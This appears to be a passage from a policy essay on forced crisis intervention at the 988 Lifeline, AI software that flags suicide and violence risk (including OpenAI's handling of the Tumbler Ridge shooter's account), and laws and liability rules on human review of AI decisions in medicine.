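The rate has also varied between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent responders, with or without the caller's agreement, on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The 336,894 later calls would have led to about 1,700 dispatches at the lower rate and about 29,000 at the higher one, compared with the 5,570 that the centres recorded. Some of the variation may be justified, because one centre may get more callers in acute danger or have no mobile crisis team nearby. But those reasons are unlikely to fully explain a seventeenfold difference, which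 suggests that a caller's treatment depended partly on who answered the call.

The 2007 figures predate the Lifeline's first policy on imminent risk, which it wrote partly in response to them. Drapeau accepts that the definition is still imprecise. It does not specify how short a "very short time frame" is, and two counsellors may judge the same caller differently. He quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who thought that suicide risk changes so much from minute to minute that any prediction of imminent suicide is "illusory".

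### The case for intervening

In a 2024 statement, the Lifeline defends its policy of sometimes involving the police. It argues that people are usually ambivalent about suicide until the crisis passes or they die, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service seems to be ambivalent. Distress can also cause the tunnel vision that Ursula Whiteside described, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs can further impair judgement. If the counsellor does nothing and the person dies, nobody can correct the mistake.

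The Lifeline also has evidence that counsellors can do too little. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened in on calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004. In 33 of the calls, a suicide attempt was in progress. Callers changed their minds in eight of these and counsellors sent emergency services in six, but in ten the counsellors did not attempt a rescue. This under-response led the Lifeline to write its guidelines.

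Later evidence supports the order of the steps. In 2012 Gould and colleagues studied 491 imminent-risk calls to eight centres. In 192 calls, counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. They sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation in 19.1% of the 491 calls and without it in 24.6%. The counsellors were assessing their own work, but if they were even roughly right, sending an ambulance as soon as someone was at imminent risk would have forced one on many people who did not need it.

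Ambivalence is a better reason to keep talking to a caller than to overrule them. A caller may want to live and still believe, perhaps correctly, that armed police at the door would make the situation worse. The argument from impaired thinking shows only that a caller might lack capacity. In most other areas of medicine, a clinician would have to establish that the particular person lacked capacity to make the particular decision.

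### The case against

The Lifeline's critics think that involuntary intervention often does serious harm and drives away people who need help. A report by Trans Lifeline draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. The survey asked how hotlines had helped or harmed people and how the threat of intervention affected them. The interviews covered hotline conversations and any interventions and hospital stays that followed. The report describes police violence, forced hospitalisation, lasting trauma and loss of trust, and says that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people are at particular risk.

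Research of this kind can show how an intervention goes wrong and why someone might never call again, but not how often either happens among millions of callers. Trans Lifeline is also not neutral, since it runs its own hotline and campaigns to end non-consensual intervention. Vibrant, which runs 988, is not neutral either, and the campaigners say officials largely refused their requests for data on interventions and outcomes.

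The two sides also count non-consensual interventions differently. Trans Lifeline includes those where someone pressured the person into agreeing, and those that began with consent but ended in forced hospital care. Some of the 2,705 rescues classified as voluntary might be non-consensual by this definition. The Lifeline's definition of a voluntary rescue also excludes coerced agreement, but the centre that sent the responders also classifies the rescue.

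The 988 Lifeline agrees with much of the criticism. It says that police contact can be traumatic and dangerous, that these harms fall disproportionately on some communities, and that a police response is of questionable value in preventing suicide. It requires counsellors to learn that a visit may reveal a young person's sexuality to their family, leave someone with an ambulance bill, or deter them from seeking help again. The Lifeline and its critics disagree about whether any of this justifies letting a caller die who might have lived. Emily Krebs, a suicide researcher at Fordham University who also worked on the Trans Lifeline report, told Mad in America that hotlines remain unsafe as long as involuntary hospitalisation is possible.

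Fear of intervention is common. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they might be forced to go to hospital. Some of these people would call anyway, so the figures don't measure how many are deterred.

A rough calculation shows how many people fear would have to keep from calling to cancel the benefit of involuntary rescue. If all 2,258 involuntary rescues did some good, and losing a caller at imminent risk does as much harm as one such rescue prevents, the answer is 2,258 people at imminent risk, or about one for every five who did call. If only half of the rescues did any good, one for every ten would be enough. Nobody has measured how many people at imminent risk stay away, so neither side can use this calculation to support its case.

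Telling callers that responders may come without their consent would address one of the critics' complaints but not the others. Trans Lifeline objects that 988 advertises itself as private and confidential without mentioning this. A short explanation early in the call would let people decide how much to say. Some would say less, and counsellors would miss some of the danger. But if the service relies on callers not knowing its rules, it cannot claim that they accepted those rules by calling.

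### What forced hospital care does

People who are rescued are often taken to a hospital, where a doctor has to decide whether to keep them. The best evidence on that decision comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of people evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit more patients than others, and patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, so the researchers could compare similar patients whose doctors were more or less likely to commit them.

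Suppose two physicians each evaluate 1,000 similar people, and one hospitalises 900 while the other hospitalises 700. If six more of the first physician's patients die than of the second's, the likely cause is the extra 200 admissions, because the two physicians treated everyone else alike. That would be three extra deaths for every 100 borderline patients hospitalised.

Among patients whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would not, hospitalisation roughly doubled both the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months and the chance of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers suggest that losing income or housing may be part of the reason.

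These results apply only to borderline cases, where physicians would disagree about commitment. They do not measure the effect on people whom every physician would have committed, and hospital may well have saved some of those people's lives. The study also began after people had reached an evaluation, so it compares keeping them in hospital with releasing them, not sending an ambulance with leaving someone at home. 988 callers may differ from the people in the study, and some of the overdose deaths may have been accidents.

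Still, the finding undermines the common assumption that forced care is the cautious choice when a doctor is unsure. The threshold for acting derived earlier holds only if intervention helps a person in danger. If hospitalisation makes a borderline patient more likely to die, a higher estimate of the risk does not justify admitting them. The doctor needs a different intervention, such as a visit from a crisis team the next morning.

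### When software raises the alarm

In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts and live videos. Its staff reviewed what the software flagged and could ask local emergency services to check on the user. The company reported more than 100 such checks in one month that year, and by late 2018 it said it had helped responders reach about 3,500 people. It does not seem to have published how many of those people were in danger or what happened after the visits.

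OpenAI has a different rule for its chatbot. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It might refer a case if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) again gives danger to others as the reason for notifying the police and announces no change on self-harm. ChatGPT shows crisis resources to users at risk of suicide and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. It may also notify a parent or, for adults who have enrolled, a trusted contact.

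Other companies may set different limits. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that AI developers have not agreed on when to escalate a case or to whom, and that each is working largely alone. They also note that clinicians accept a duty of care with enforceable legal limits on when to act, while chatbots accept no such duty.

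It is reasonable to treat threats to others separately, because the fifth premise covers only decisions about oneself. A user who plans to shoot other people is also deciding about the lives of people who have not consented to the danger. The user still has an interest in privacy, especially if the threat turns out to be fiction or anger, but their refusal is not enough to rule out intervention.

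### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

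According to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), automated software detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the user had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

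The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, that some recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. The letter mentions no disagreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

In both versions of events, the software found the case and passed it to people, as the safeguard requires. The decision went wrong at the next stage, when people applied a threshold for calling the police. If the press reports are right, some reviewers also reached the better judgement but lacked the authority to act on it. Better detection might have caught the second account, but it would not have solved either problem.

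It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because the public has not seen what the reviewers saw. They may have read many accounts with violent content whose owners never hurt anyone. Global News reports that OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, so outsiders may eventually see enough to judge. The company is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

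OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that a case can qualify for referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. A looser rule will flag more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers. OpenAI said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown by outcome or place (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company plans to publish its first safety report on these cases in early 2027.

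Counting referrals would not reveal another case like Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI never referred the account in that case. To find such errors, OpenAI would have to let outside experts re-examine a random sample of accounts its reviewers decided not to report. The 988 Lifeline could do the same with calls that ended without a dispatch.

Some Canadian ministers wanted to go further and threatened a new law. In an interview with the technology news site BetaKit, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned against rushing to require disclosure. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report them, and he saw no significant difference with chatbots. The comparison is fair on privacy, but OpenAI already monitors conversations for violence, so part of the question is what it should do when it finds danger.

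### What changes when software starts the process

People who call 988 have chosen to contact a suicide prevention service, which the Lifeline takes as a sign that they are ambivalent about dying. Someone who writes about death to a chatbot, or posts about it for friends, has not made that choice, so the Lifeline's argument for overriding a refusal of help is weaker when software starts the process. A larger share of the software's alarms will also be false, because it scans everyone's conversations and most people are not in crisis.

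When software starts the process, the steps that make a forced rescue a last resort can also be lost. A 988 counsellor has to ask, listen and try to agree on a plan before sending anyone. Under OpenAI's published procedure, trained staff assess the flagged conversation in context, but the procedure does not describe them speaking to the user. Without doing so, even skilled reviewers may have no way to learn whether a gun mentioned in the transcript exists.

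The closest parallel at 988 to an alarm raised by software is a call from a worried relative or friend. In the 2020–21 figures, centres recorded 493 involuntary and 334 voluntary rescues on these third-party calls, whereas voluntary rescues were more common in the main figures. Relatives may call only when things are already desperate, which would explain some of the difference, but it is also harder to get someone's agreement when talking to somebody else. The 988 Lifeline requires centres to try to reach the person at risk directly in these cases, for example through a three-way call. A company whose software raises the alarm about suicide could adopt the same rule and have a trained counsellor contact the user before anyone contacts the emergency services.

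OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence. That may be sensible if the user is extracting instructions, but it also removes the easiest way to ask what they intend. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a user in a crisis may itself harm them. OpenAI also cannot count on a parent to step in. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when suicide or self-harm came up on teenagers' accounts.

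OpenAI's rule against referring self-harm cases avoids most of the damage that critics attribute to 988, but it is too broad. A user might write that they have just swallowed a bottle of pills, give their address, and stop replying. The danger is serious and near, the user has not refused help, and there may be no time to wait for an answer. An ambulance is probably the least intrusive step that could work, so the ordinary emergency exception applies. The exception does not apply to a user who writes calmly that they have thought about dying for years, have no plan and want no visitors. Because OpenAI's rule is based on the category "self-harm", it requires the same response to both users. Under a rule based on the three conditions, the company would send help to the first and let the conversation with the second continue.

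## What the law counts as human review

A company like OpenAI can mostly choose when a person reads a conversation about suicide and what that person may do next. Hospitals, clinics and insurers have less freedom, because a growing number of laws require a human to take part in decisions about patients. A signature probably satisfies some of these laws. Others require that the reviewer be able to overrule the software, and a few require the reviewer to consider each patient's case.

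### Decisions based solely on software

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It would normally apply to a hospital that let software alone decide to refuse someone an operation.

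A decision that involves a person may no longer be "solely" automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities rule this out by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam similarly found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers for suspected fraud.

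In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have little protection, because the agency could deny deciding anything and the lender could not explain the score.

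The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to hospitals. If doctors refuse a treatment to nearly everyone with a low score, the company may be making the decision, even though a doctor signs every refusal. But the SCHUFA case concerned contracts, and the court did not specify how strongly a score must influence the decision. A German court had found in that case that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

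Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the fallback described earlier, a crisis service needs a texter's consent before sending anyone, but under Article 22 consent lets software decide without a human. The patient can still get human review and contest the result, but only by asking. Decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient's consent may therefore be the easiest way for an online clinic to take the doctor out of the decision.

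The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to automate most significant decisions if they tell people and allow them to object, to get human review and to contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

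### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its most demanding rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that ranks emergency calls and many AI medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
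- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

A company can meet this requirement even if the overseer never uses any of these abilities. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for a diagnosis or an emergency call. It also does not mention time, one of van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions for real oversight.

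Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for preventing automation bias between the companies that provide AI and the organisations that use it. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the hospital controls workload and staffing. That awareness may not help much, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice. Hospitals do have to ensure that their overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

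As of December 2026, no hospital has to comply with Article 14, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which would include software for ranking emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers public authorities' systems. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic program in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

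Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether people press a stop button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

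### Insurers and clinics in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have written their own. By the end of 2025, 21 states had a total of 33 laws on AI in health care, according to a legal overview on Mondaq.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use software to decide whether care is medically necessary. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reports that only a licensed physician or other licensed professional may make that decision. The statute requires them to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It explicitly bars software from denying, delaying or changing care, which seems to leave room for automatic approvals. This asymmetry is sensible because a wrongful refusal usually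 harms the patient more than a needless approval does.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is stricter about the reviewer's reasoning. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a colleague or a program.

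California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. Its wording weakened as it passed through the legislature. The April draft barred clinical decisions based solely on software and required clinics to ensure that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on the software's output (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). By July, a clinic only had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement (Medical Board of California, second *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). Hospital groups, insurers and the medical-records company Epic had opposed the bill, though for many of them the opposition applied only if the legislature did not amend it.

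Law firms describe the final version differently. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgement, and Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) a duty to preserve the provider's ability to do so. Sheppard's account matches the July text and is probably the safer reading. The law sets no minimum time for a review, but it bars clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Professional boards can discipline clinicians who break the rules.

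Another new California law, SB 947, gives employees stronger protection than AB 1979 gives patients. Holland & Knight explain that from July 2027, an employer who wants to discipline or dismiss someone because of a program's output must corroborate it with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This rule will apply to a hospital that wants to dismiss a nurse on software's advice. AB 1979 does not require doctors to have independent evidence before they follow software's advice about a patient.

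SB 503, also effective in January 2027, addresses bias in clinical decision support. Developers and users must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could worsen access, care or outcomes for people of a particular race, sex or age, among other characteristics, and take steps to reduce the risk. Developers must document their training data and how well it represents different groups, and clinics must monitor the results. That monitoring will catch errors made with high confidence only if it includes cases the software never flagged.

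### Therapy, chatbots and medical software

In 2025, Illinois passed HB 1806, one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. It prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or holding therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan AI generates, but the law does not define "review." It also prohibits therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states, which could stop them from using software to look for signs of suicidal thinking. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026, objecting that it was so broad that it would harm legitimate clinical tools.

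Under the state laws on suicidal talk with companion chatbots, the human who responds is usually a counsellor at a separate crisis service. Several of these laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection. Hanson notes that the term is undefined and knows of no widely validated way to predict self-harm outside clinical settings. Attorneys general usually enforce these laws, and in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington individuals can also sue. Most of the laws make operators report how many referrals they make, but that number doesn't include the cases a chatbot missed. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about having wondered about death lately as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

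The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still has difficulty qualifying because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption requires that clinicians be able to do this review, but the FDA does not monitor whether each clinician does it.

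### Two hundred approvals in an hour

Suppose a physician approves 200 AI recommendations in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and rejects none. The table shows how each of the main rules would apply to this physician in the place where that rule is or will be in force.

| Rule | What it would ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did the physician have a real influence on the decisions? | Probably not, so the hospital would need an exception such as explicit consent |
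| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Did the system enable the physician to understand and override it? | Possibly, whatever the speed |
| California SB 1120, for denials | Did the physician consider each patient's history and circumstances? | Almost certainly not |
| Arizona HB 2175, for denials | Did the medical director review each case and exercise independent judgement? | Almost certainly not |
| California AB 1979 | Did the clinic take reasonable steps to preserve the physician's ability to judge? | Perhaps, if the physician chose the pace; probably not, if the clinic imposed it |
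| Illinois HB 1806, for treatment plans | Did a licensed professional review and approve each plan? | Approved, yes; reviewed, unclear |

The laws on insurers' denials come closest to requiring judgement, because they specify what the reviewer must do in each case. The physician could not have read 200 histories in an hour, because spending two minutes on each would have taken more than six and a half hours.

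Speed alone is weaker evidence when the decisions are easy. A physician might need only 18 seconds to renew a skin cream for a healthy adult. The approvals are much harder to defend if the software was wrong. Suppose an audit finds that ten of the 200 recommendations contained serious errors. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each error would have about a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. A regulator could use that result to show that the physician was probably not judging the cases. None of the rules in the table explicitly requires such an audit.

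### Who is liable

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In California, the standard is the care a reasonably careful physician would have taken in similar circumstances. Using software does not change that test much. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the professional who confirms an AI's suggestion responsible for the decision. As the tools improve, a doctor might also be negligent for ignoring them.

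Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said the health care provider is liable in most US states.

Critics object that this puts the blame on people who cannot prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The physician with 18 seconds per case fits the description if the clinic set the pace and the vendor did not disclose the error rate.

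The American Medical Association (AMA) made a similar case in an issue brief in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA believes physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. The AMA wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a risk. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital pay for claims against the company that built the software. The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from the change, but the principle would not excuse a doctor who ignored an obvious error.

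If a faulty program recommends ten times the right dose and a doctor approves it, the vendor can argue that the doctor's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the vendor's mistake and the injury. California's AB 2575, which nearly became law, would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. According to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would also have banned retaliation against workers solely for overriding the software or relying on it, while leaving intact their duty to meet the standard of care.

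Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that the labor commissioner lacked the expertise to judge clinical standards and that the "solely based on" test was impractical. Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom did not discuss the liability clause in his veto message. California requires clinics to preserve a doctor's ability to disagree with software, but it did not adopt the bill's specific protection for doctors who do.

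The EU has gone further on vendors' liability. Its new product-liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defective program can therefore claim from the maker without proving negligence. The maker's liability to the patient is not reduced if a third party, such as an inattentive doctor, also contributed to the harm.

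The main reply to the critics is that someone has to be answerable. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a speaker who said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though the same speaker wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. If a hospital, a vendor and a doctor share responsibility, each can blame the others. This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but that person need not bear all of the cost. A doctor can answer for failing to read a record while the vendor pays for a defect that no reader could have found. Anderson sees a possible sign of shared liability in the malpractice insurance that Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription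 pilot, has bought.

### Whether responsibility makes reviewers careful

Another argument for holding reviewers fully responsible is that it gives them a reason to check. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested a mild form of this in a randomised experiment with 96 licensed physicians. Each diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and could change their own if the two differed.

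Physicians told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence also matched their accuracy much less well. The group reminded about responsibility specifically when they and the AI disagreed did best, at 71.7%.

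Each group had only 24 physicians, so the results are consistent with full responsibility raising accuracy by almost ten percentage points or lowering it by nearly nine. The experiment reminded physicians of their responsibility, but none faced a lawsuit, and a real threat of liability may have a different effect. The best group's result is more useful to designers because it suggests prompting the reviewer when a conflict arises, though Liu and Wu warn that people may come to ignore the prompts.

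### Whom people blame

In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI's help. Respondents could choose more than one party, and 49.5% named the developer and 28.3% the institution. These opinions concern responsibility in general and do not predict how a court would divide the damages.

Jurors have to decide whether a particular doctor acted reasonably. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, put that question to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople. Everyone read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came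 to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dose given | What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
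| Standard | Rejected the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, participants gave doctors a higher average rating for the same dose if the AI had recommended it. Among American adults, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose. The difference was clear only for the unusual dose among German physicians, and only for the standard dose among German adults. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, even though rejecting it meant giving standard care.

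The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. Participants read a short story without hearing experts or discussing it with other jurors. They rated only the doctor, so the results do not show how they would have divided blame between the doctor and the vendor. Still, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has some reason to approve the software's advice, even when it is wrong. To encourage reviewers to disagree when they should, a hospital could promise in writing to defend any doctor who overrides the software and records a clinical reason.
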